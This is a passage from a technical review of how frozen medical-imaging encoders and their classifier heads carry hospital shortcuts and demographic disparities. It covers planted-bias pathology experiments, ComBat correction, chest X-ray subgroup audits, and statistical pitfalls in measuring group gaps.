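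This is weak evidence against the transfer of bias. With ten encoders, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. Ramos and colleagues also suggest that the small network made the systems more alike, because it had to translate every encoder's output into a form that the same language model could use. The average similarity between the systems' embedding spaces rose from 0.940 to 0.994. This explanation would not apply to most clinical classifiers, because a diagnostic head does not have to match a fixed language model.

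Two papers from October 2026 suggest that correcting either layer is difficult. *BiasFlow* tried to weaken an encoder's dependence on gender while the encoder learned to recognise blond hair. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new head to detect smiles, with mixed results. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* tested corrections to frozen features on car pictures with two shortcuts at once, the background and a nearby object. Methods that relied on a language model to name the shortcut did worse than an uncorrected linear classifier.

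### A planted link between hospital and diagnosis

In pathology, a classifier can use the hospital that prepared a slide as a shortcut if that hospital contributes most of the cancers in the training set. Laboratories use different stains, scanners and ways of processing tissue, and these leave visible traces in the image.

Carretero and colleagues planted this link in the data used to train classifier heads on six frozen pathology encoders. The four tasks were separating benign from malignant skin tumours, finding cancer in lymph nodes, telling apart two types of breast cancer, and telling apart two types of lung cancer. Each dataset contained 204 to 626 slides from two hospitals.

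The researchers measured the strength of the link with Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. With two diagnoses and two hospitals,

*V* = √(χ²/*M*), where χ² = Σ (observed − expected)²/expected.

Here *M* is the number of training slides, and the sum covers the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. Suppose a training set has 100 cancer slides and 100 benign ones, with 100 slides from each hospital. If hospital and diagnosis were unrelated, the expected count would be 50 slides in each combination. If 75 of the cancer slides come from hospital A and 75 of the benign slides from hospital B, every count differs from the expected one by 25. Then χ² is 50 and *V* is 0.5. At *V* = 1, all the cancer slides come from one hospital and all the benign slides from the other. The biased set of portraits in the CelebA experiment had a *V* of 0.6.

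The researchers trained the heads on equally sized sets of slides with *V* at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They drew ten random training sets at each level and used five-fold cross-validation, which rotates the slides held back for testing. *V* was always 0 in the test slides, so the hospital gave no information about the diagnosis. The researchers scored the heads by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two diagnoses. A head that used only differences between hospitals would score 50%, the same as guessing.

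To summarise the five results, they introduced the area under the Cramér's *V* curve, or AUCC. It is the area under a plot of balanced accuracy *B* against *V*, with straight lines between the points:

AUCC = ¼ (½*B*₀ + *B*₀.₂₅ + *B*₀.₅ + *B*₀.₇₅ + ½*B*₁).

Accuracy generally fell as the link grew stronger. The table shows the AUCC for two aggregators, as a percentage averaged over the four tasks. An aggregator is the part of the head that combines patches into a slide. ABMIL takes a weighted average of the patches, while TransMIL also lets the patches influence one another. ComBat is a correction explained below.

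| Encoder | ABMIL | ABMIL with ComBat | TransMIL | TransMIL with ComBat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 85.0 | 84.0 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| KEEP | 76.5 | 74.4 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
| Virchow2 | 72.2 | 70.6 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| UNI2 | 71.9 | 70.7 | 70.3 | 69.8 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 67.7 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| KAIKO | 67.3 | 67.1 | 65.3 | 66.0 |

The choice of encoder mattered much more than the choice of aggregator. With ABMIL, CONCH scored almost 18 points higher than KAIKO, whereas ABMIL beat TransMIL by an average of only 1.2 points. The spread between encoders depended on the task. With ABMIL, the six encoders scored between 82 and 89 on skin tumours, but between 62 and 89 on the types of breast cancer.

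The researchers set *V* themselves, so the fall in accuracy for a given encoder is causal evidence that heads rely on the hospital's signature when it helps predict the label in the training data. The ranking of the encoders is weaker evidence about what makes them robust, because nobody assigned their properties at random. CONCH and KEEP, which had the highest average scores, both learned from text as well as images, but two examples are too few to tell whether the text was the reason.

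AUCC also mixes a head's general accuracy with its resistance to the shortcut. A hypothetical head whose balanced accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, 84%, 76% and finally 50% as *V* rises has an AUCC of 79.5%, the same as a head that stays at 79.5% throughout and is unaffected by the planted link. KEEP may be a real example. Its embeddings showed relatively little clustering by hospital, yet with ABMIL it had the lowest score of all six encoders on lymph nodes, 54.8, perhaps because it was poor at that task rather than susceptible to the shortcut.

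### When the hospital outweighs the disease

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, reduced this ambiguity by dividing each encoder's drop in performance by how far above chance it performed before they planted the link. They tested 20 frozen encoders with linear heads. On their main dataset, a probe could identify the hospital from every encoder's embeddings with a balanced accuracy of at least 91%, so the encoders hardly differ in whether they encode the hospital.

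The encoders differed more in how strongly the hospital shaped distances between embeddings. For each patch, Grisi and colleagues took the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, *d*(same diagnosis), and to the five nearest with a different diagnosis from the same hospital, *d*(same hospital). They defined the margin as

(*d*(same hospital) − *d*(same diagnosis)) / (*d*(same hospital) + *d*(same diagnosis)).

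A positive margin means that the features depend more on the diagnosis than on the hospital. The median ranged from 0.20 for the encoders CONCH and Virchow2 to −0.44 for Hibou-L. At −0.44, patches from the same hospital with a different diagnosis are less than half as far away as patches from other hospitals with the same diagnosis. Even the best encoders had some patches with negative margins.

Encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy when the researchers planted a link between hospital and diagnosis. On three datasets, the rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 for test patches from hospitals in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 for patches from unfamiliar hospitals, where other differences also affect performance. A developer could use the margin to choose an encoder before training a head, but calculating it requires patches with known diagnoses from several hospitals. The rankings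 may not fully apply to whole slides. Virchow2 matched CONCH on the median margin but scored 13 points lower in Carretero and colleagues' experiment with ABMIL.

Distances between features matter most directly to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the closest training images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined the mistakes of such classifiers on ten encoders, without planting a bias. With one encoder, Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest neighbours responsible for an error came from the same hospital as the misclassified image, compared with about 20% of neighbours expected if the hospital had played no role. A linear head can give less weight to directions that separate hospitals, so it may not make the same mistakes.

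### Why ComBat did not solve the problem

ComBat is a standard method for removing differences between batches of data, first developed for measurements of gene activity. It estimates how the mean and spread of each feature differ between hospitals, then removes those differences while trying to preserve biological ones. Carretero and colleagues applied it to the embeddings and compared the results for all 48 combinations of encoder, aggregator and task.

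ComBat lowered the AUCC in 34 combinations and raised it in 14, with an average change of −0.63 percentage points. The effects ranged from a gain of 7.8 points for CONCH on lymph nodes to a loss of 8.5 points for KEEP on breast cancer. ComBat raised the AUCC in nine of twelve combinations on lymph nodes but in only one on breast cancer.

This is likely because a strong link makes the effects of hospital and diagnosis hard to separate. At *V* = 1, every difference between the two hospitals' average embeddings is also a difference between the two diagnoses, and the training data cannot show how much of it comes from each. Removing the hospital's effect may then also remove evidence of the disease. In addition, ComBat corrects only shifts and changes of scale, so a more complex hospital signature could remain. Developers with access to the weights can instead try to change the encoder, as *Robustifying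 pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) did with ten pathology encoders.

### How a hospital can stand in for a group of patients

Hospitals serve different populations, so a head that relies on which hospital a slide came from can treat groups of patients differently without detecting anything about the patients. Suppose 80% of patients in group 1 and 20% of those in group 2 attend hospital A. If the head adds an amount *c* to the logit of every slide from hospital A, the average logit rises by 0.8*c* in group 1 and 0.2*c* in group 2, so the logits of equally ill patients in the two groups differ by 0.6*c* on average. An audit at a single hospital would not find this disparity, because the head treats both groups alike within each hospital.

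*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) reports evidence of this substitution in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of slides from many hospitals. The researchers trained ordinary networks, not heads on frozen encoders, to predict patients' genetic ancestry from breast-cancer slides. When slides from the same hospital could appear in both the training and the test data, the AUROC was 0.798. When all of a hospital's slides had to be in one set or the other, it fell to 0.507, close to chance. The networks had mostly learned which hospitals treated patients of which ancestry. For colorectal cancer, the AUROC fell only from 0.883 to 0.795, so this may not explain all of the ancestry signal there.

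Among the sites that contributed breast-cancer slides, only the University of Chicago had a majority of patients of African ancestry. Networks trained on its slides misclassified its patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry more often than networks trained without those slides. This comparison involved only 20 patients, three of whom had European ancestry.

The signature does not depend on such differences between patients. Howard and colleagues identified the hospital from slides with AUROCs of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the type of cancer, but from clinical characteristics alone with an average of only 0.623. Average AUROCs from slides stayed above 0.85 after stain colours were standardised. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (Zhang, 2025) used slides only from White women aged 60 to 79. A small network could still distinguish four hospitals using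 frozen features, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.99, though the sample had only 20 slides per hospital.

Features can reveal which institution supplied a slide even when the encoder was not trained on pathology slides. *Biased data, biased AI* used features from a network pretrained on non-medical images to identify, with 70% accuracy, which of more than 140 institutions had supplied a TCGA slide. Features from a similar network trained on TCGA slides raised the accuracy to over 86%.

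These studies support each step from hospital to patient group, but the pathology experiments that planted a bias did not test all the steps together. Carretero and colleagues measured accuracy across all patients and did not compare groups by race, sex or age. The disparity a given *V* would cause depends on how unevenly the groups are spread across hospitals.

### How strong the links are in real data

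Planting a link shows how a head behaves when its training data contain a shortcut of known strength, but not how strong such links are in clinical practice. The same is true of shortcuts planted in other data, such as EEG recordings. As a rough comparison, the original slide counts published by Carretero and colleagues give a *V* of about 0.03 for skin tumours and lymph nodes and about 0.07 for breast and lung cancer, far below most of the levels in the experiment. These values may be unusually low, because the design required two hospitals that each had enough slides of both diagnoses. AUCC gives equal weight to the whole range of *V*, so half of the score comes from links stronger than 0.5.

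Other collections contain clearer associations. Howard and colleagues found that cancer stage varied significantly between hospitals for all six cancer types they examined. For breast cancer, progression-free survival and receptor status, which guides treatment, also varied significantly. A dataset that combines cancer patients from one hospital with healthy people from another would have a *V* of 1.

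Real shortcuts can also come from biology, and these are harder to recognise than a yellow square. ICT Health's *AI cancer prediction models may rely on visual shortcuts* describes a study of models that predict mutations from tissue slides. Mutations in the BRAF gene often occur together with microsatellite instability, a defect in DNA repair, so a model may predict the mutation from signs of the instability. The prediction fails in patients who have one without the other. According to The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable Shortcuts*, the researchers recommend reporting results separately for such subgroups.

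Good average results on new data do not prove that shortcuts are rare. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are often more accurate on new data too, which some researchers take as a sign that harmful correlations are uncommon. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that this pattern often arises from averaging over very different examples, and identified coherent subsets of the new data in which it does not hold.

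A developer who knows which hospital each training case came from can calculate *V* between hospital and diagnosis before training a head. If *V* is 0.1, the experiments at low *V* are the relevant ones, and a collapse at *V* = 1 is weak evidence about how the planned classifier will behave.

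## Subgroup audits of classifiers built on frozen encoders

A subgroup audit tests a finished classifier on new patients and compares its errors between groups. The test data contain no artificially added bias, so the audit measures disparities at the size they have in ordinary clinical data. The disadvantage is that such a disparity can have several causes.

### The first audit of a chest X-ray encoder

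In 2023, Glocker and colleagues audited Google's CXR Foundation on 127,118 X-rays of 42,884 Asian, Black and White patients from the CheXpert collection. Google had trained this encoder on everyday images and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, using labels from radiologists' reports to train it to tell normal images from abnormal ones. The researchers trained a linear head and two MLPs, with three and five hidden layers, on the encoder's features. For comparison, they trained a DenseNet-121, a common image network, end to end on the same CheXpert images.

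The researchers first examined the features with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which embeddings vary most. The first three directions mainly separated sick patients from healthy ones. Along each of them, the researchers compared men with women and each racial group with the other two, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two groups' cumulative distributions. Ten of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference with CXR Foundation, but only four did with the DenseNet.

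Sex and race therefore shifted CXR Foundation's embeddings along directions that also carried information about disease. This does not show that the heads relied on sex or race, because a head can weight several directions so that the shifts cancel out. It also does not show that the DenseNet encoded less about either. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) saw no clear pattern by sex, race or age when they plotted the first two PCA directions of six other encoders' embeddings, but MLP probes predicted patients' sex from the same embeddings with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.97.

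Glocker and colleagues then measured performance on four labels, with thresholds that gave a false-positive rate of 20% over all patients. For "no finding", Youden's J was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average over all groups, depending on the head. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), it was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. These differences are relative, so a J 7% below an average of 0.60 would be about 0.56. The DenseNet had smaller relative disparities. The three heads gave similar results, which suggests that the linear head's simplicity was not the main cause of the disparities. The researchers concluded that the encoder may be unsafe for clinical use.

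### Balancing the test set

The racial groups in CheXpert differ in size, age and the prevalence of each disease. To avoid mistaking these differences for bias, Glocker and colleagues randomly sampled images from the test set, with replacement, to build new test sets in which the groups were balanced on all three.

For example, suppose a classifier head has a Youden's J of 0.70 for patients under 60 and 0.50 for older patients, regardless of race, and the disease is equally common at all ages. If three quarters of group A but only one quarter of group B are under 60, J is 0.65 in group A and 0.55 in group B. Resampling so that half of each group is under 60 gives a J of 0.60 in both, because the original gap came entirely from the groups' different age distributions.

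Resampling can balance only what the dataset records, so one group may still have milder disease or more images from portable machines. Drawing the same few patients repeatedly adds no information about a small group. A balanced test set also does not show how the classifier would perform in a clinic where patients in group B are older. Those patients would still get worse results, even though race was not the reason.

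### What the comparison with the DenseNet leaves open

Freezing was only one of several differences between the two systems. More than 700,000 of the X-rays used to train CXR Foundation came from India, and Glocker and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to the racial disparities. All the DenseNet's weights, by contrast, were trained on images from the hospital that supplied the test set.

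The heads on CXR Foundation also performed worse overall, and were much worse at detecting an enlarged heart in every group. When average performance is lower, the same absolute gap is a larger relative disparity. For example, a gap of 0.04 in Youden's J is 6.7% of an average of 0.60 but 10% of an average of 0.40.

The researchers argue that freezing may explain part of the disparity, since fine-tuning could have overridden biases in the features. Comparing a fine-tuned CXR Foundation with the frozen version would test this directly, but Google's interface did not allow fine-tuning.

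### Other frozen encoders on chest X-rays

Two conference abstracts from 2025 extended the comparison to more encoders. In *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues compared underdiagnosis rates on 243,331 frontal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. They trained each classifier twice, once with labels that a rule-based program extracted from radiologists' reports and once with labels from a large language model. The table gives the underdiagnosis gap between Black and White patients in percentage points.

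| Classifier | Rule-based labels | Language-model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| Head on RAD-DINO | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Head on CXR Foundation | 6.6 | 5.4 |

With the rule-based labels, the 95% confidence interval for the supervised network runs from 5.5 to 8.8 points and includes the values for both frozen encoders. Here CXR Foundation did not have a larger racial gap than a conventional network, so freezing an encoder does not always increase disparities. The result does not refute the earlier audit, which used images from another hospital and a different measure.

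In *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Chavoshi, Li and colleagues audited three encoders (RAD-DINO, CheXagent and Google's encoder) on 1,304,022 X-rays. They separated normal from abnormal images in two ways. The simpler method compared each embedding with typical normal and abnormal embeddings, balanced across demographic groups. The other used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Switching from the simpler method to XGBoost raised RAD-DINO's AUROC on frontal images from 0.83 to 0.95, and the other two encoders' from 0.87 to between 0.96 and 0.97.

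Disparities persisted despite the better head and were largest by age, where underdiagnosis differed by up to 28 percentage points between the best and worst age groups. CheXagent had the highest AUROC and the smallest average disparity in underdiagnosis, at 6.7 points. Google's encoder had the second-highest AUROC but the largest average disparity, at 8.4 points, so a developer cannot infer how encoders rank on disparity from their overall accuracy. Chavoshi and colleagues take the remaining gaps as a sign that demographic signals in the embeddings influence the classification. That is possible, but they did not measure whether the classifiers relied on those signals, and age gaps can have other causes.

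*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* reports similar patterns for MLP heads on CheXpert. The underdiagnosis rate was 17 points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group with the encoder BiomedCLIP, and 14 points higher with RAD-DINO. The rate was about 10 points higher for Black than for White patients with both encoders, and almost the same for both sexes.

The researchers found smaller gaps in NIH ChestX-ray14, another American collection, and describe its pattern as different. Part of the contrast comes from the choice of reference group, which was patients aged 40 to 60 in the NIH data but evidently patients aged 60 to 80, the largest group, in CheXpert. In both collections, patients aged 40 to 60 had a higher underdiagnosis rate than those aged 60 to 80, by 7 to 9 points in CheXpert and 6 to 10 in the NIH data.

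Error rates also differ most by age in CT scans. *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* tested linear and MLP heads on three frozen encoders, MedImageInsight, MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP. It used INSPECT, a dataset that pairs scans of the lung arteries with health records. One task was to diagnose a blood clot in the lungs, and the other seven were to predict later outcomes. The classifiers missed 63% to 80% of cases among patients aged 18 to 40, compared with 31% to 41% among those aged 75 to 90. This gap was larger than those by sex or by race and ethnicity in all eight tasks. Adding the structured health records to the scans raised the AUROC by at most 0.003 in most cases.

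### Why age gaps can be so large

Young adults are ill less often than older adults, and a difference in base rates alone can produce a gap in underdiagnosis, as in the first example in the theory section. To show how large the gap can become, we can keep the same disease score but assume that 10% of young patients and 50% of older ones have the disease, and that the clinic flags anyone whose probability of disease is above 30%.

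A head that uses both the score and the patient's age group flags young patients who score above 1.67 and old patients who score above 0.58. It misses 37% of sick young patients and 8% of sick old ones, and raises false alarms for 5% of healthy young patients and 28% of healthy old ones. As before, AUROC is 0.92 in both groups and the probabilities are correct.

Comparing groups on both error rates and AUROC can help distinguish the effect of base rates from the effect of an embedding that contains less disease information for one group. Such an embedding would also lower that group's AUROC.

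### Ranking and thresholds

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, made this comparison on a large scale. For chest X-rays, they trained 117 linear heads, one for each combination of nine public encoders and 13 findings. They set each head's threshold to detect 80% of cases in the validation data and applied it to all patients. Two of their hospitals, the sources of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, record race. The table shows the differences between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values.

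| Test patients | Heads with a significant AUROC difference | Heads with a significant difference in false positives | Median difference in AUROC | Median difference in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals together | 40 of 117 | 117 of 117 | 0.059 | 21 points |
| MIMIC-CXR only | 0 of 117 | 107 of 117 | 0.060 | 12 points |
| CheXpert only | 0 of 117 | 54 of 117 | 0.034 | 6 points |

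Within each hospital, false alarm rates differed significantly between racial groups, but the heads' ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones did not. Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed cases. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the typical head wrongly flagged 13% of Hispanic and 28% of White patients without the finding, but it detected 50% of cases among Hispanic patients and 70% among White patients. Youden's J was similar, at 0.37 for Hispanic and 0.42 for White patients, so most of the difference is a trade-off between the two kinds of error. An audit that reported only false alarms would have made the heads look better for Hispanic patients.

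Pooling data from different hospitals exaggerated the disparities. On the pooled data, the RAD-DINO head for pneumothorax wrongly flagged 34% of X-rays of Asian patients and 11% of those of Hispanic patients. But all the Hispanic patients in the test data came from MIMIC-CXR, while about three quarters of the Asian patients came from CheXpert, so the difference between these groups largely reflects a difference between two hospitals with different equipment and patients.

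Similarly, insurance type can be a proxy for age. Lotfinia and colleagues found that, within each hospital, half of the heads had significantly different AUROCs for patients with different types of insurance. None did when the comparison was between patients of similar age, although the smaller groups also made differences harder to detect.

For age, by contrast, AUROC varied significantly between groups in 64 of the 117 heads, even within hospitals. These heads ranked patients less well in some age groups, so base rates and thresholds cannot be the whole explanation. The images may be harder to read at those ages, the labels may be less accurate, or the embeddings may contain less of the relevant information.

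### Comparisons with radiologists

An audit can also compare a classifier's disparities with those of doctors. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared radiologists with CheXzero, an encoder trained on X-rays and their reports. CheXzero matched or outperformed the radiologists at detecting three findings in 666 CheXpert images, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But its underdiagnosis rates differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did.

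These diagnoses came from zero-shot classification, which uses no labelled examples and no trained head. CheXzero has a second network that embeds text, and Yang and colleagues checked whether an X-ray's embedding was closer to that of "The patient has pneumonia" or "The patient has no pneumonia". A disparity may therefore come from the text network or the wording of the prompt, and a head trained on the same image embeddings could behave differently. The researchers did train a linear probe for demographics. It identified patients' sex with an AUROC of 0.92 and Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78, while three radiologists guessed race hardly better than chance.

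Radiologists also supplied the reference labels, which weakens the comparison of diagnoses. If radiologists commonly make the same mistake in one group, CheXzero would be marked wrong for disagreeing with it, while radiologists who shared the mistake would be marked right. The groups were also small. About 5% of CheXpert images show Black patients, so a test set of 666 images with the same mix would include about 36 images of Black patients, only some of whom would have a given disease.

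Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a conventional supervised network of similar accuracy. CheXzero had smaller disparities on held-out images from MIMIC-CXR, the collection it was trained on. On the four other collections, the supervised network generally had smaller disparities. The system with smaller disparities in an audit at one hospital may therefore have larger ones at another.

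Sourget and colleagues also used zero-shot classification to test CheXzero and five similar systems on MIMIC-CXR. AUROC differed clearly by age but less by sex and race. The exception was Asian patients, for whom performance was often much higher or much lower than for other groups. The researchers suspect this is because there were few Asian patients with each disease.

### How many patients an audit needs

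The difference between the best and worst groups can never be negative, so chance alone makes it larger than zero. If *m* is a group's result on some measure, the observed difference is

Δ = max *m* − min *m*.

To estimate how large Δ would be if all groups were equal, Lotfinia and colleagues redrew the test patients at random 1,000 times. Each time, they subtracted each group's actual result from its result in the new sample, which left only the variation due to chance, then subtracted the smallest of these differences from the largest. For AUROC by race in MIMIC-CXR, the typical head had a Δ of 0.060, and chance alone would produce 0.046 on average.

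The researchers resampled whole patients because many patients have several X-rays, which tend to resemble one another. Treating each image as independent makes the data look more informative than they are. When the researchers shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any difference was due to chance, tests that treated images as independent showed a significant difference in false positives 52% of the time. Tests that treated patients as the independent unit did so 5% of the time, which is the expected rate.

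The opposite error, missing a real disparity, is also common when a group is small. Lotfinia and colleagues added noise to the scores of the smallest of these shuffled groups, which made the heads worse at ranking its patients. At the highest noise level, the median AUROC difference was 0.078, but the test detected a difference only 64% of the time. At half that noise level, the median difference was 0.042 and the test detected it 25% of the time. Finding no significant racial differences in AUROC within hospitals therefore does not prove that AUROC was equal across racial groups.

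The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' reassuring result. Their classifier heads trained on MedImageInsight embeddings had an average AUROC difference of at most 1.8 points between men and women and no significant differences by age. However, the whole dataset had fewer than 9,000 X-rays, and for pneumothorax the standard deviation of the AUROC across five age groups was as high as 6.3 points.

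Large disparities for rare findings need similar care. Yang and colleagues report that CheXzero's underdiagnosis rate for multiple nodules in PadChest, a Spanish collection, differed by 24 points between men and women (95% confidence interval 22.5 to 26). Only 102 images showed this finding. If half came from women, sampling error alone would give an interval of about 17 points on either side of the estimate, so the published interval is almost certainly too narrow. The broader pattern is more convincing, since the gap between age groups exceeded 20 points for 45 of 48 findings.

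### Demographic information throughout the embedding

Several audits also measured what the embeddings encode. In *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, Santos, Marzullo and colleagues trained MLP probes on embeddings from CXR Foundation (1,376 dimensions) and BiomedCLIP (512 dimensions). The probes could predict age, sex, ethnicity and type of insurance.

The researchers then ranked the numbers in the embedding by how strongly they influenced each probe, deleted the most influential ones and retrained the probe. Even with half of the embedding deleted, the AUROC for sex fell by less than 0.01, and predictions of the other attributes barely changed. Disease prediction also stayed stable.

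This can happen when many numbers each carry a little of the same information. Suppose men and women differ by only 0.15 standard deviations in each of 1,376 independent numbers. A probe that used one number would have an AUROC of 0.54, but one that combined them all would exceed 0.999. With half of the numbers removed, the combined probe would still reach 0.997.

Deleting individual numbers from an embedding is therefore a poor way to remove information about a patient's sex. The experiment does not show whether a head relies on sex, since its disease predictions could be stable either because it does not use sex or because the remaining numbers carry the same signal. Sourget and colleagues likewise found that differences between groups were spread over many numbers.

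### CT, pathology and other kinds of data

Outside chest X-rays, some studies measure only whether embeddings encode demographics. Zheng, Jacobs and Parekh (2024), in *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings*, used Google's CT encoder on lung scans from a cancer-screening trial. A linear probe predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.998 and estimated age with a typical error of 3.8 years. For race, the average AUROC was 0.88, but the probe correctly classified only 18% of Black patients and 25% of Asian patients, compared with 99% of White patients. About 94% of the scans came from White patients, so the probe nearly always predicted "White", even though its scores ranked patients fairly well. They did not test a disease classifier, so the study provides no evidence about clinical disparities.

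*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied a frozen encoder to 1.3 million slides from 257,322 patients and 25 organs. Attention-based heads predicted sex with an average AUROC of 0.83, age group with 0.73 and self-reported race with 0.66. The AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 in the pancreas to 0.79 in skin.

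Diagnoses also differ between racial groups, so the heads could have used diagnosis to predict race. To reduce this effect, the researchers trained heads on sets of cases with similar diagnoses. These heads still predicted race from skin slides with an AUROC of 0.73.

*Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models* (Vaidya and colleagues, 2024) audited diagnoses made by pathology models. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing bias in pathology AI*, standard systems performed differently across demographic groups, and larger foundation models partly reduced the differences. For X-rays, by contrast, Glocker and colleagues found that the foundation model had the larger disparities.

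A later analysis of several major pathology models, described by Harvard Medical School, still found unequal performance by gender, race and age in detecting and distinguishing cancers. Chen and colleagues cite a study of many cancer types that found significant disparities in 29.3% of diagnostic tasks. This percentage depends partly on the number of patients, because a test with few patients in one group can easily miss a disparity.

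Lotfinia and colleagues also trained heads on frozen encoders to detect malignant skin lesions and glaucoma. They found no significant differences by skin type, race or ethnicity. But the glaucoma test set included only 244 Asian and 104 Hispanic patients, and AUROC differences by race and ethnicity would have had to reach about 0.08 to 0.10 to be significant. Age again mattered more; the typical difference in false-positive rates between age groups was 32 points for skin lesions and 42 for glaucoma.

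The choice of encoder may have little effect on disparities in eye-image classification. *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* reports that accuracy gaps by age and sex were consistent across all encoders. In *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested attention-based heads on brain MRI and found few large AUROC gaps by age, sex, race or scanner.

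### Tracing a disparity to a layer

Label errors can create an apparent disparity even when neither the encoder nor the classifier head is at fault. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients in both groups, but one in five patients labeled as sick in group B is actually healthy. The measured sensitivity in group B is then 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 10% = 66%, 14 points below the true value.

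Real label errors seem to matter too. When Khosravi and colleagues replaced rule-based labels with labels from a language model, racial gaps shrank by about a fifth and age gaps by 35% to 46%. They think the new labels were more accurate. Better labels can change both what the head learns and how the audit scores it, so either effect or both could explain the smaller gaps.

Even accurate labels would not show which layer is responsible for bias. Kim and colleagues point out that earlier audits did not distinguish between real clinical links, such as a disease being more common at some ages, and effects of the model. To isolate the head's contribution, researchers have to keep the encoder fixed and vary the head, as Gupta and colleagues did with RAD-DINO. On the INSPECT benchmark, training that penalised age information reduced MedImageInsight's age gap in underdiagnosis from 33 to 7 points,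 while the AUROC fell by only 0.011. Most of that gap was therefore avoidable, despite any disease information missing from the scans or the encoder's output.

Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained 22 encoders on chest X-rays using different training methods and, for some, racially balanced data. They added an untrained encoder with random weights, then trained the same kind of linear head on each encoder. The median racial difference in false-positive rates within hospitals was 9.2 percentage points for the public encoders, 9.6 for those pretrained on balanced data and 9.3 for the random one.

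A disparity of this size can arise without pretraining, because an encoder with random weights cannot have learned a bias. More likely sources are the images, the labels, differences between the patients, and the effects of the classifier head and its threshold. The experiment did not include CXR Foundation, so that encoder's pretraining may still have contributed to the disparities that Glocker and colleagues found.

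## Comparisons of heads, adapters and fine-tuning

Testing whether freezing itself worsens disparities requires training the same head on the same encoder twice, once with the encoder frozen and once with it fine-tuned, and comparing the results for each patient group. Such comparisons are hard to find for medical encoders. Most studies vary only the head, compare systems that also differ in other ways, or report average performance without comparing groups.

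### Why freezing might carry bias forward

Glocker and colleagues argued that a frozen encoder is more likely to pass on its biases because training for the clinical task cannot change how it computes features. They expected that if those features separate patients by sex or race, the head would learn separate mechanisms for the different groups. CXR Foundation's features seemed to make this possible. Their three main directions of variation explained 37% of the variance, compared with more than 53% for the DenseNet trained on disease labels. The researchers took this as a sign that CXR Foundation captures more information unrelated to disease.

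An MLP or attention head can learn separate mechanisms for different groups, such as weighing the signs of disease differently for women and men. A linear head cannot, because it gives each feature the same weight for every patient. If one feature marks the patient's sex, a linear head can use it only to raise or lower all women's scores by a fixed amount. If separate mechanisms were the main cause of disparities, more flexible heads should tend to produce larger disparities.

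Glocker and colleagues also thought that fine-tuning the encoder was unlikely to remove its biases and might lead it to exploit shortcuts in the clinical training data. The experiments with planted bias support both points. Fine-tuning on balanced data removed an encoder's sensitivity to a yellow square, which training a new head did not do, but fine-tuning failed to remove a gender bias from portraits.

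Pretraining on a biased population does not always have a visible effect. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* describes two encoders trained the same way, one on 904,170 eye photographs from London and the other on the same number from Shanghai. The researchers found performance gaps between age groups, but minimal effects of sex and ethnicity.

### Three heads on one frozen encoder

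Gupta and colleagues tested whether more flexible heads produce larger disparities. They trained the first section's linear, MLP and attention-pooling heads on frozen RAD-DINO, using 332,249 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They resampled the test images to represent demographic groups equally without changing how common each finding was. The table shows the overall AUROC.

| Finding | Linear head | MLP | Attention pooling |
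|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.772 | 0.786 | 0.808 |
| Consolidation | 0.772 | 0.805 | 0.828 |
| Lung lesion | 0.769 | 0.802 | 0.817 |
| No finding | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.840 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.908 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| Pneumonia | 0.791 | 0.812 | 0.855 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.940 |
| Support devices | 0.816 | 0.847 | 0.883 |

Attention pooling did best on all eight findings, with an average gain of 0.049 over the linear head. It has far more parameters than the other heads and receives more of the encoder's output, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters more.

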